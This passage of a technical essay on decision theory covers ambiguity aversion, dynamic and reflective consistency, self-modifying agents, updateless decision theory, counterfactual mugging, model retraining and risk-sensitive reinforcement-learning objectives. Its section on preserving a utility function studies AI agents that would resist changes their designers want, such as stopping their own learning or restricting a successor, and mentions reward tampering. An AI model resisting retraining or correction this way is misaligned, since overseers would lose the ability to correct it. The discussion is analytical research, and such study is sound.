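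The repair can lead the board to make worse choices. Suppose there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 blue balls, and the board will first learn whether the ball is green. It compares a bet on red with a bet on "blue or green". All the original experts agree that the first wins with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. But one expert thinks there are no green balls, and another thinks there are no blue ones. Combining the first expert's view of green with the second's view of the remaining balls produces an expert who is certain that the ball is red. The bet on "blue or green" is then worth 0. The bet on red is worth 1/9, because the chance that the ball is not green could be as low as 1/3, and the chance that a ball that isn't green is red could also be as low as 1/3. The enlarged board therefore bets on red, although every original expert considered that bet half as likely to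 win as the other.

Bastianello and colleagues say this ranking reflects the additional ambiguity that the schedule creates. They also report an objection by Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who think dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. Faro and Lefort take a similar view in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019). They require dynamic consistency for rankings that the agent can justify to others with hard evidence, but not for choices the agent makes only because it has to choose something. This avoids the strange preference for red but still allows the original reversal.

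### One fixed flow of information

Enlarging the set is unnecessary if the agent's beliefs already concern one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The agent thinks that the chance of a move up lies between $(1-k)/2$ and $(1+k)/2$, whatever has happened so far. If an act will be worth $a$ after a move up and $b$ after a move down, its value now is

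$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{k}{2}\,|a-b|$$

The agent averages the two later values and subtracts a penalty proportional to the difference between them. It repeats this calculation from the last step back to the first to get today's value. The resulting set of priors is rectangular because the agent specified its beliefs at each step separately.

Mathematicians call such a valuation a *nonlinear expectation*. It is time consistent, like an ordinary expectation, but the value of two acts held together need not be the sum of their separate values. A bet that pays the size of the next move and the opposite bet are each worth $-k$, but holding both is worth 0. Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, formulated a continuous-time version of multiple priors. In such valuations, the penalty depends on how strongly an act's value responds to the random movement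 at each moment.

Other rules also avoid reversal on a fixed schedule. Siniscalchi (2011) gives a dynamically consistent and branch-independent version of a model that starts from a single prior and adjusts expected utility for ambiguity. The agent updates the prior by Bayes's rule, and the adjustments must satisfy a counterpart of rectangularity.

### Why the order of learning matters

The order of learning can also change which act the step-by-step cautious agent prefers. Suppose it holds (9, 0, 0) and has no choices left to make.

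| What the agent learns first | Act after valuing each cell | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Whether {1, 2} occurred | (2.25, 2.25, 0) | 0.75 |
| Whether state 1 occurred | (9, 0, 0) | 1.50 |
| The exact state | (9, 0, 0) | 1.50 |

The agent prefers a sure 1 to the act if it first learns whether {1, 2} occurred, but prefers the act if it first learns whether state 1 occurred. Under the first schedule, the agent is cautious about the same prize twice, once about reaching {1, 2} and again about state 1 within it, so state 1 gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, compared with 1/6 under the other schedules.

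The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.75 to avoid hearing about {1, 2} before it learns the exact state, even though the news could not affect any decision. The original cautious agent turned down information only to avoid the choice it would later make.

Requiring consistency on every possible schedule to remove this dependence would force the agent to obey P2. The agent would then need consistent valuations at every event, so the theorem of Berton and colleagues would apply.

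### Separate states for events and acts

Some models avoid the conflict by dropping the assumption that the agent learns about the same states that determine an act's payment. *Dynamic consistency for non-expected utility preferences* uses one state space to model events and another to define acts. If the two spaces differ enough, some preferences are dynamically consistent but violate the Sure-Thing Principle. The information schedule must then consist of partitions of the space that models events.

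This model gives up more than P2. Separating the two spaces typically gives the agent reasons that are not consequentialist in the economists' sense, so the model also has something in common with resolute choice.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Expected Utility with State Ambiguity*, Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) keep expected utility but allow a single state to correspond to several observations instead of exactly one. They show that Ellsberg's choices can then be compatible with both expected utility and dynamic consistency. As with the earlier redescription of Ellsberg's urn, whether the agent appears to violate the Sure-Thing Principle depends on who defines the states and how.

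### When an AI agent knows its schedule

A step-by-step valuation suits a system that learns facts on a known schedule. For example, a control system that reads the same sensors every second can predict what kind of fact it will learn next, though not what the reading will be. The schedule can also branch, so that one reading determines which test comes next.

An assistant that answers users' questions and searches the web has no such list. Hill points out that an agent may be sure it will learn some event without knowing which set of possible answers that event will come from. The events it expects to learn then do not form a single partition of the states that determine its payments, so the argument that its priors must be rectangular no longer applies.

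The agent can add the question itself to its description of the world. Suppose the step-by-step cautious agent holds (9, 0, 0) and considers the questions "did {1, 2} occur?" and "did state 1 occur?" equally likely, whatever the true state. If it hears the question before the answer, the act will then be worth either 0.75 or 1.5, which makes it worth 0.94 today. If it hears the question and answer together, the act is worth 1.125 today. Whether the agent prefers the act to a sure 1 therefore depends on whether it hears the question separately. The agent can still plan consistently if it has listed every question and how each might arrive.

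An agent that chooses its own questions changes its learning schedule with each choice. Hill argues that such an agent should evaluate each choice using the beliefs it would have right after choosing. It may then reasonably refuse information that would replace something else it expected to learn. An AI agent with a limited number of searches often faces this choice, since each search leaves one fewer for other questions.

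The guarantee against reversals no longer holds if the agent learns the answer to a question it did not foresee. Suppose the step-by-step cautious agent expects to learn first whether {1, 2} occurred, and holds (0, 4, 4), worth 1.5. A trader offers to swap this act for (0, 0, 10), worth 1.67, for a fee of 0.1, and the agent accepts. The trader then unexpectedly reveals whether state 1 occurred. If it did not, the agent considers only states 2 and 3, where its new act is worth 2.4 after the fee. Switching back would cost another 0.1, but the old act would still be worth 3.8 after both fees, so the agent pays to switch back. Across the three states it ends up with (−0.1, 3.8, 3.8), which is worse in every state than the act it started with.

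Changing the schedule can be costly even before the agent learns any answer. The trader could buy (9, 0, 0) from the agent for 0.8, announce that the first question will instead be whether state 1 occurred, and sell the act back for 1.4. The agent would lose 0.6 in every state.

Hill suggests that someone whose later preferences differ from those she expected may be excused from the charge of irrationality, "though perhaps not of foolishness". That may be fair, but the trader can still exploit such an agent.

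The agent could protect itself by using Machina's rule whenever it receives an answer that was not on its schedule. In the first case, it would continue to compare whole acts and keep (0, 0, 10). But it would then need a record of ruled-out payments, like the resolute agent's, because its choice would depend on them. If state 1 would have paid 10 instead of 0, the agent would prefer the sure 4 under the same rule.

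## Whether an agent would rewrite its own future valuations

An agent that foresees a preference reversal has a reason to change itself before the reversal happens. Resolute choice and step-by-step valuation both prevent reversals, but the discussion so far has assumed that an agent follows one or the other. If the agent can rewrite its own decision rule, we can ask which rule it would choose and whether that rule would obey the Sure-Thing Principle.

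### The price of binding oneself

Suppose again that state 3 pays 0. The cautious agent foresees that it will choose $g$ after learning {1, 2}, so it expects to end up with (4, 4, 0), worth 1.33, instead of (9, 0, 0), worth 1.5. A fee paid in every state lowers an act's value by the amount of the fee, so the agent would pay up to 1/6 to change its later choice, which means it is not reflectively consistent.

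An agent that expects many such choices would rather install a general rule than make a separate commitment for each one. The table compares three rules, assuming the agent already knows the payoff in state 3.

| Later rule | If state 3 pays 0 | If state 3 pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the cautious rule to the remaining states | $g$, worth 1.33 | $g$, worth 5 |
| Choose the highest average | $f$, worth 1.5 | $f$, worth 3.17 |
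| Keep to the plan that was best at the start | $f$, worth 1.5 | $g$, worth 5 |

The third rule, which is Machina's, does best in both columns. The agent would therefore make itself resolute, but it would still violate P2 because its choice would depend on what state 3 pays. The second rule maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to the amount paid. It fixes the problem in the first column, but in the second column the agent would pay up to 1.83 to avoid installing it. Any successor that obeys P2 and is not indifferent between $f$ and $g$ must choose the same act in both columns, so it does worse than the third rule in one of them. Wanting to prevent reversals is therefore not enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer.

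### Rules that recommend against their own use

The agent may have to choose a successor before it knows which problem it will face. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether state 3 yields 0 or 10. The agent will see how the coin lands and then choose between $f$ and $g$, this time without learning anything about the state. The six combinations of coin and state are equally likely.

| Choice if state 3 pays 0 | Choice if state 3 pays 10 | Average | Worst | Value |
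|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $f$ | 4.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| $f$ | $g$ | 4.50 | 0 | 2.25 |
| $g$ | $f$ | 4.50 | 0 | 2.25 |
| $g$ | $g$ | 4.33 | 0 | 2.17 |

Once the coin has landed, an agent following the cautious rule chooses $f$ if state 3 pays 0 and $g$ if it pays 10. Before the toss, however, the same rule favors a plan to choose $f$ whatever state 3 pays, because a payment of 0 is possible under every plan and so only the average matters. The agent would therefore pay up to 1/12 before the toss to be replaced by one that maximizes the average.

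*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) calls a decision theory *self-undermining* if it does not count itself among the theories an agent may use. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which permits the Allais choices, is self-undermining. The published successor to that draft, *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025), finds that risk-sensitive theories are self-undermining under some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions the agent will face. Savage's expected utility theory is never self-undermining, because the expected utility of a strategy is an average over the problems the agent might face, so choosing the best option in each problem also gives the best strategy.

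Pettigrew offers the test as an improvement on money pumps. A money pump shows that a theory does badly in one sequence of decisions, but the theory may do well enough in other situations to make up for it. Judging the theory therefore requires weighing the situations against each other, and Pettigrew uses the theory itself to weigh them, to avoid begging the question. The test also avoids Hedden's objection that different time-slices are like different people, because it needs only a single decision.

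Pettigrew also argues that a self-undermining theory cannot be correct. If all its verdicts about what is permissible were correct, it would surely be permissible for an ideal agent to follow them. Yet one of those verdicts is that following them is impermissible. Showing that a theory is not self-undermining proves much less, since a theory that permits every option also recommends itself.

The argument applies to a rule that is applied to each problem separately as it arises. An agent that chooses one strategy for all the problems it might face, and then follows it, passes the test whatever rule it uses to rank strategies. In the coin example, the cautious agent would choose $f$ in both cases, as an expected utility maximizer might. But its ranking of strategies still violates P2, because if state 3 paid 10 however the coin landed, the agent would instead choose $g$ in both cases and value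 that strategy at 5.

Agents without exact probabilities are harder to classify. Pettigrew concluded in his draft that nearly all the rules proposed for them undermine themselves. The 2025 paper says the popular rules never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require the agent to coordinate its choices across problems as if it were maximizing expected utility. Picking at random among the options such a rule allows is often impermissible by the rule's own standard.

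### Preserving a utility function

The cautious agent would change how it combines outcomes but not what it values. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self shares them. Everitt and colleagues tested this argument in the model with the chess program and found that whether the agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its future.

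- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function and predicts that it will keep following its current policy, whatever modification it makes.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that it will follow whichever policy it installs.

For a realistic agent with history $h$, the value of an action $a$ that installs policy $\pi'$ is

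$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi'}\big]$$

Here $u$ is the next step's utility, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $V^{\pi'}$ is the value of following $\pi'$ afterward. Both $u$ and $V^{\pi'}$ are calculated with the current utility function.

Suppose the chess program earns an average reward of 0.6 per step by playing well and would earn 0.1 per step if it stopped trying to win. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 10. Now the program considers replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

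| Type of agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic program makes the change, because afterward it will rate everything as perfect. The ignorant program is indifferent and might make the change by accident. The realistic program counts 0.6 for the current step and only 0.1 for each later one, so it refuses.

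Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent installs will choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so a successor that would act suboptimally after any of them has a lower expected value than the original policy, and an optimal agent would not install it. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. It also does not stop a chess-playing program from tampering with the chessboard software that sends it rewards.

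The theorem assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly, knows what each modification would do, and has a utility function and predictions about the world that do not depend on the modifications themselves. It also assumes expected utility. The cautious agent, which Everitt and colleagues do not discuss, shows why this last assumption matters. It foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current values, yet it wants to modify itself. A successor that takes $f$ acts suboptimally by the rule the agent will use after learning {1, 2}, but installing that successor raises the value of the agent's act today. The proof's step from "worse after one observation" to "worse overall" is valid for expected utility because a policy's value is a weighted sum over observations.

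A realistic agent resists some changes that its designers may want. For example, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. The agent described earlier, which was unsure which of two reward functions was correct, has no such reason, because learning the answer does not change its utility function.

Small errors can also undo the guarantee. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be, up to a constant factor, as large as

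$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound reaches its maximum at step 67, where it equals 10, everything the agent could have earned. The bound grows because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of 10 at step 67 counts for less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may install a successor that will eventually perform terribly.

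An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate utility function does not deteriorate this way. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01, its worst-case loss is about 0.2, no matter how much time has passed. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will perform this badly.

### Trusting one's later choices

The realistic agent computes the value of each successor in full, which is rarely possible in practice. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent at one moment as *trusting* the agent at another if the first does not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. One reason to study tiling is that a safety property is of little use if the system will later want to remove it.

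In this model, a policy assigns an action to every possible observation, and some actions rewrite what the policy does at other observations. The *effective policy* $\text{eff}(\pi)$ describes the resulting behavior without any rewriting. It replaces each self-modifying action with a harmless action that looks the same from outside, and directly specifies the choices that the modification would have forced. For example, if the cautious agent installs a device that makes it take $f$, the effective policy is to pretend to install the device and then take $f$ anyway.

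The results concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Roughly, an agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it made any observations. It calculates expected utility from its prior, the probabilities it started with, and does not replace them with updated ones. There are two main versions:

- *UDT 1.1* chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility.
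- *UDT 1.0* chooses an action for one observation at a time, while uncertain about what it does at the others.

By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy under *policy fairness*, the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The environment may then reward or punish what the agent does, but not how the agent came to do it. For any self-modifying policy $\pi$, the policy $\text{eff}(\pi)$ has the same effective behavior without self-modification, so by fairness it has the same expected utility.

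Demski and colleagues state the theorem for expected utility, but their proof works for any ranking of whole policies that treats policies with the same effective behavior as equally good. The cautious agent can therefore tile in this sense if it uses its usual rule to choose the best whole policy and then follows it. Its options then already include "take $f$ if {1, 2} occurs", so it would no longer pay 1/6 for a device that forces it to take $f$.

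Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want a result that satisfies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. Two greens pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability $q$, regardless of what it presses now, then red is worth $5q$ and green is worth $10(1-q)$. It presses red whenever $q$ exceeds two-thirds, even though two greens would pay more.

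Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming *policy coordination*. This means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action that policy prescribes, considered individually, must be at least as good as the agent's action at the same observation. If UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action, the effective version of its policy would be equally good overall, by fairness. The harmless action in the effective version would then be at least as good as the self-modifying one, by coordination, which contradicts the strict preference.

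This assumption resembles decomposability, though Demski and colleagues do not make the comparison. Both rule out the trap in which the cautious agent sticks with $f$ in both pairs of states because switching only one choice to $g$ would make its plan worse. An agent in this trap would pay up to 1.75 for a modification that switched both choices at once.

Policy coordination is stricter than decomposability in one way. Under decomposability, if a second policy is better than the first, at least one of the two partial changes must be an improvement. Coordination requires every action of the second policy to be at least as good as the one it replaces, even if the two policies are only tied. Suppose two reds and two greens both paid 10 dollars. An agent that always pressed red would have an optimal policy, which decomposability allows. But changing one press to green would cost it 10 dollars,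 so coordination fails. Coordination is weaker in another way, because it concerns only the policy that the agent actually follows, while decomposability covers every pair of acts.

Neither condition requires P2. The investor choosing between a wind farm and a reactor violated P2 but had decomposable preferences. No other plan was as good as her best one, so coordination holds if she follows it.

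Theorem 3 is an attempt to derive trust from the agent's reasoning about its own decision procedure. Each self-modification can now change only one other choice. Suppose action $m$ would force the agent to choose $b$ at a later observation.

1. By a finer fairness assumption, $m$ is worth the same as its harmless look-alike, given that the agent will choose $b$ anyway.
2. This is at most the value of the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
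3. The agent is assumed to have faith in its own maximization. It expects to do at least this well if its later choice is whatever belongs to the best combination, even if it does not yet know what that is.
4. By another coordination assumption, the later choice that is best when considered separately also belongs to the best combination.
5. The agent knows that it will make the later choice that is best when considered separately, so it already expects to do this well without $m$.

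An agent that applies the cautious rule from scratch after learning {1, 2} fails at step 4. The best plan includes $f$, but $g$ looks best later.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and consider the third step a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The third theorem explains how an agent could trust choices it cannot predict, but it rules out by assumption most of the ways those choices could turn out badly.

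### When one branch affects another

The agents discussed so far that had a reason to rewrite their decision rules either violated P2 or failed to coordinate with themselves. But an agent that obeys P2 and updates by Bayes's rule can have such a reason too. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

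Suppose the agent's utility equals the money it gets. Once it has seen heads, it can only lose by paying, so it refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent would therefore pay up to 45 dollars in advance to bind itself to pay 10 dollars on heads, so it is not reflectively consistent even though it obeys P2.

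The reason becomes clear if we treat the payments on heads and tails as if they could vary separately.

| | Tails pays 100 | Tails pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 on heads | 45 | −5 |
| Refuse on heads | 50 | 0 |

In each column, refusing is better by 5, as P2 requires. But the agent cannot choose within a column. If it pays on heads, it gets 100 on tails, and if it refuses, it gets 0 on tails, so paying is worth 45 and refusing is worth 0. P2 compares spliced acts, which change what happens on heads and leave tails the same. Omega's prediction makes such a change impossible.

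If we include Omega's prediction in the description of the state, each act has a fixed outcome in every state, but the agent's policy influences which state is true. This violates a different assumption of Savage's, that acts don't influence which state is true. Pettigrew's result that expected utility theory recommends itself depends on the same assumption. The student who argued that studying is pointless overlooked this kind of influence.

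The agent is still dynamically consistent, because that condition applies only to plans that agree outside the event the agent learns, and the two plans available here also differ on tails. Reflective consistency is more demanding because it covers every change the agent could make to its later decisions, including changes that affect what happens in other branches.

An agent that follows UDT pays the 10 dollars without binding itself, because it still evaluates its policy from the point of view it had before the toss. Policy fairness holds, since Omega responds only to what the agent would do. Such an agent does not always ignore evidence, however. Demski and colleagues imagine a coin of unknown bias that the agent watches for several tosses before the one that counts. If Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, paying is worth it only if

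$$-10p + 100(1-p) > 0$$

where $p$ is the probability of heads given the tosses the agent has seen. The agent should therefore pay if $p$ is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases its payment on how likely the agent was to pay across all the tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it has seen.

More generally, UDT gives the same answer as ordinary updating if the agent's choice after one observation has a negligible effect on the value and probability of the other branches. Expected utility is a sum, so the terms for those branches cancel when the agent compares its options. The cautious agent has no such guarantee, because its choice can depend on the payment in state 3 without affecting that state. P2 lets an agent ignore payments that its choice cannot change, and the absence of influence between branches ensures that payments in other branches are of this kind.

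### Updatelessness and the case for independence

In December 2022, Scott Garrabrant answered the LessWrong question *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* by calling expected utility maximization a mistake. Garrabrant argued that reflectively stable agents are updateless and keep caring about worlds in which they would have observed something else. But every argument for utility that Garrabrant knew of assumes or implies that an agent stops caring about those worlds once it makes an observation. If rational agents do not stop caring, these arguments do not support independence.

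This is a fair criticism of the arguments that combine dynamic consistency with branch-independence, because an updateless agent rejects branch-independence. It also applies to Gustafsson's money-pump arguments, which assume that unreachable parts of a decision tree do not matter. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further and denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. But Savage's appeal to P2 did not depend on what an agent does after learning. He thought it was plausible as a constraint on preferences between plans, and the discovery of updateless agents does not affect that judgment.

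Wei Dai questioned independence in 2009, shortly before introducing UDT. Dai considered agents that are uncertain about where they are in the world rather than about what the world is like. Suppose someone is copied while asleep, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Perhaps only one of the vaccines works, and the goal is for at least one of the two to get a vaccine that works.

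Both should press C. But the outcome "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other person gets. Independence assumes that we can evaluate one possibility without considering the others. This assumption is natural when only one possibility is real, but here both people exist. Nesov replied by extending the point to ordinary uncertainty, arguing that what an agent does in one possible world can depend on what it would do in another. Counterfactual mugging is an example of this dependence.

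Applying independence to whole policies can answer both points. "One person gets A and the other gets B" is an outcome with its own utility, and so is each combination of payments in the mugging. UDT 1.1 evaluates policies this way. It maximizes expected utility and pays Omega, so an agent can pay without giving up independence at the level of policies.

This answer does not explain why an updateless agent should rank policies by expected utility at all. Arguments from money pumps and reversals derive the form of an agent's preferences from the requirement that its choices at different decision points be consistent. An agent that chooses its whole policy in a single decision has no other decisions to make consistent with it, and Theorem 1 confirms that such an agent can avoid self-modification with any fair ranking. Another answer to *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* offers a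 practical defense. It suggests that expected utility maximizers may be close to stable under self-modification, which makes them a useful starting point for predicting what an AI system will do after it has examined itself. This defense seems reasonable when an agent's choices in one branch do not affect the other branches.

Updatelessness has its own drawback, because the agent remains tied to its earliest beliefs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that a prior may be wrong. An agent that keeps every commitment it would have made at the start may then follow a bad strategy forever, even after it has seen enough to know better. The problem is worse if the prior also covers mathematics, because an early mistake in reasoning could have the same effect. It is also unclear how far back the agent should look, and some versions of UDT go back to before the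 agent existed. Demski and colleagues acknowledge one part of this problem, that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power may be almost arbitrary, and they have not yet found a satisfactory way around it.

The essay's alternative is an agent that uses everything it knows now to decide which commitments to make from now on. Such an agent would bind itself to pay in any counterfactual mugging it expects to face. But if it first heard of the arrangement after the coin had landed heads, it would refuse and see no reason to have been a different kind of agent. It gives up the chance of some payments from Omega so that it can correct its early mistakes. This works only if the agent has time to learn before it makes permanent changes, since an agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it starts running may commit itself when it knows almost nothing.

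## Learned systems and repeated retraining

An agent that rewrites itself judges each possible successor by the agent's current values. When developers retrain a system, they choose the successor, and the training procedure need not preserve the system's earlier values. We can still ask whether the successive versions behave like a single agent learning facts.

### Why retraining is not conditioning

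Conditioning on an event removes some of the terms $V_j$ from the additive representation of an agent's preferences and leaves the rest unchanged. Retraining adjusts the parameters that determine all the valuations, so it can alter any term, including those for states unrelated to the new examples.

Retraining that multiplies each $V_j$ by a positive constant is equivalent to learning, but some alterations match no possible evidence. Suppose a system considers two states equally likely and values $x$ dollars at $x$ in each. It prefers both (9, 0) and (0, 9) to (4, 4), because 9 is more than 8. After retraining, it values $x$ dollars at $\sqrt{x}$ and prefers (4, 4) to both, because 4 is more than 3. Evidence for state 2 could explain why it stopped preferring (9, 0), and evidence for state 1 could explain why it stopped preferring (0, 9), but no evidence could explain both changes.

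The rankings of a series of retrained models would count as one agent's conditional valuations under three conditions. Here $\succeq_0$ is the original model's ranking, and $\succeq_t$ is the ranking after $t$ rounds of retraining.

1. A single initial ranking $\succeq_0$ covers all the acts that later versions will compare, including acts whose outcomes depend on what the training data will reveal.
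2. Each later ranking is the restriction of the initial one to some event $A_t$. For all acts $f$, $g$ and $h$, $f \succeq_t g$ if and only if $f_{A_t} h \succeq_0 g_{A_t} h$.
3. Training on $A$ and then on $B$ gives the same ranking as training on both at once.

The second condition requires P2, as does Savage's definition of preference given an event. The original model must satisfy P2 at every event it might learn in a round of retraining.

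If each round restricts the previous ranking in this way, the third condition follows. Restricting to $A$ and then to $B$ means comparing $f_B h$ with $g_B h$ on $A$, and those acts differ only where $A$ and $B$ both occur. Actual training procedures often lack this property. For example, a rule might move a stored probability halfway toward 1 after a success and halfway toward 0 after a failure. Starting from 0.5, a success followed by a failure gives 0.375, and a failure followed by a success gives 0.625. A single update on both results, halfway toward their average, leaves the probability at 0.5. An agent that began with a uniform prior over the success rate and updated by Bayes's rule would reach 0.5 in all three cases.

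### Updates that the agent cannot foresee

The first condition is hard to meet because the original model would need preferences about cases that neither it nor its developers have thought of. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, studies this problem for beliefs. Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent. Under Bayes's rule, this person must still give heads an even chance after 100 heads in a row. The person could avoid this by allowing in advance for a biased coin, but a long run of strictly alternating heads and tails would then only strengthen the belief that the tosses are independent and fair. To avoid every such problem, the person would have to list every possible pattern beforehand. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move.

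The alternative is to keep a simple model and replace it when the data become too surprising. Weinstein calls such a replacement a *paradigm shift*. It breaks Bayes's rule, so a bookmaker can exploit an agent that does it. The earlier edit to the four-state agent shows how. Before the edit, a dollar in state 2 counted three times as much as a dollar in state 1, so the agent would be just willing to accept a bet that wins 1 in state 2 and loses 3 in state 1. After the edit, the two count equally, so it would accept a bet that loses 1 in state 2 and wins 1 in state 1. Together, the bets lose 2 in state 1 and break even in every other state.

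Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss is small if shifts are rare. A bookmaker can be sure of winning at most the probability that the person initially gave to a shift, multiplied by the largest amount the person stakes along any course of events. Someone who would abandon the fair-coin model only if the first ten tosses all came up heads initially gives a shift a probability of 1/1,024. If the stakes never exceed 100 dollars, the guaranteed loss is at most about 10 cents. The bookmaker profits only if the shift happens, and to guarantee a profit must spread that gain over all the cases in which it does not.

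This offers little reassurance about a system that its developers retrain every month whatever happens. If each round changes its valuations in a way that conditioning would not, the probability of a shift is 1, and the bound equals the entire stake. Weinstein gives a similar warning about people who find every sequence of tosses surprising in its own way. A company that uses a model to trade also keeps the old model's contracts when a new model replaces it, so the company can bear the loss even if no single version does.

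Another of Weinstein's results shows that inconsistency across a shift is hard to detect. Anyone who revises beliefs in this way makes the same decisions on almost all bets as some ordinary Bayesian with a more complicated prior. The two can differ only on bets placed before a possible shift that depend on what happens after it. So if retraining changes only a system's beliefs, an observer can describe its versions as one consistent agent until someone asks the original model about events that would follow the retraining.

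Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model an agent that knows it will be tempted to read too much or too little into new evidence. For example, it may now think that a good signal should raise the chance of success to 0.6, but expect to be tempted to raise it to 0.9. If it resists halfway, it will act on 0.75. Because it regards 0.6 as correct, it may prefer to have fewer options later. A system that could predict its next retraining would have a similar reason to restrict what its successor can do.

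Epstein and colleagues also report, from related work, that an agent that repeatedly underreacts to evidence still learns the truth eventually, while one that overreacts can become certain of something false. This suggests that retraining that moves beliefs too little in each round may do less lasting harm than retraining that moves them too far, though both are inconsistent.

### Objectives that work stage by stage

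Valuations can also come apart over time without any retraining, because of what the developers train a system to maximize. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The sum of the rewards in one run is called the return, and the usual objective is its expected value. For a task with a fixed number of stages, one can compute the best policy backward from the last stage:

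$$Q_h(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_h(x,a)] + \sum_{x'} p_h(x' \mid x,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(x',a')$$

Here $Q_h(x,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $x$ at stage $h$, $R_h$ is the immediate reward, and $p_h$ gives the probability of each next situation $x'$. The method works because an improvement in one later situation always improves the total, whatever happens in the others.

Developers who worry about rare disasters may prefer a different objective, commonly *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over some worst share of outcomes. Suppose four states are equally likely and the system maximizes the average over the worst half of outcomes. If state 1 does not occur, it chooses between a safe and a risky action.

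| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst half, at the start | Worst half, without state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Risky | 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 1.5 | 6 |

At the start, the best plan is to take the safe action. Once the system has ruled out state 1, the worst half is one and a half of the three remaining states. For the risky action, these are the 3 and half of a 12, which average 6, so the system now prefers the risky action. A backward computation would also choose the risky action at the last stage, and would therefore get 1.5 instead of 2. The objective violates P2 because the risky action would be better from the start, by 7.5 to 4, if state 1 paid 12.

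Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, work out which objectives one can optimize exactly in this backward fashion. They consider tasks with finitely many stages and no discounting, and they let the computation track the full probability distribution of the return. An objective must then have two properties:

- *Independence*: if one distribution of returns is better than another, mixing both with the same third distribution does not reverse the ranking.
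- *Translation*: adding the same amount to every return does not reverse the ranking either.

CVaR fails independence, but an objective can also satisfy independence and fail translation. One example is a system that maximizes the expected square root of its return. If it has earned nothing so far, it prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, but if it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble. This system maximizes expected utility and has consistent plans, but its choice depends on past rewards, which the backward computation does not record.

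Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous objectives with both properties are, up to a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged, the expected return and the exponential utilities

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\lambda$ sets the attitude to risk. This is the entropic family that Kupper and Schachermayer reached from time consistency. With discounting, even the exponential utilities need a risk parameter that changes from stage to stage.

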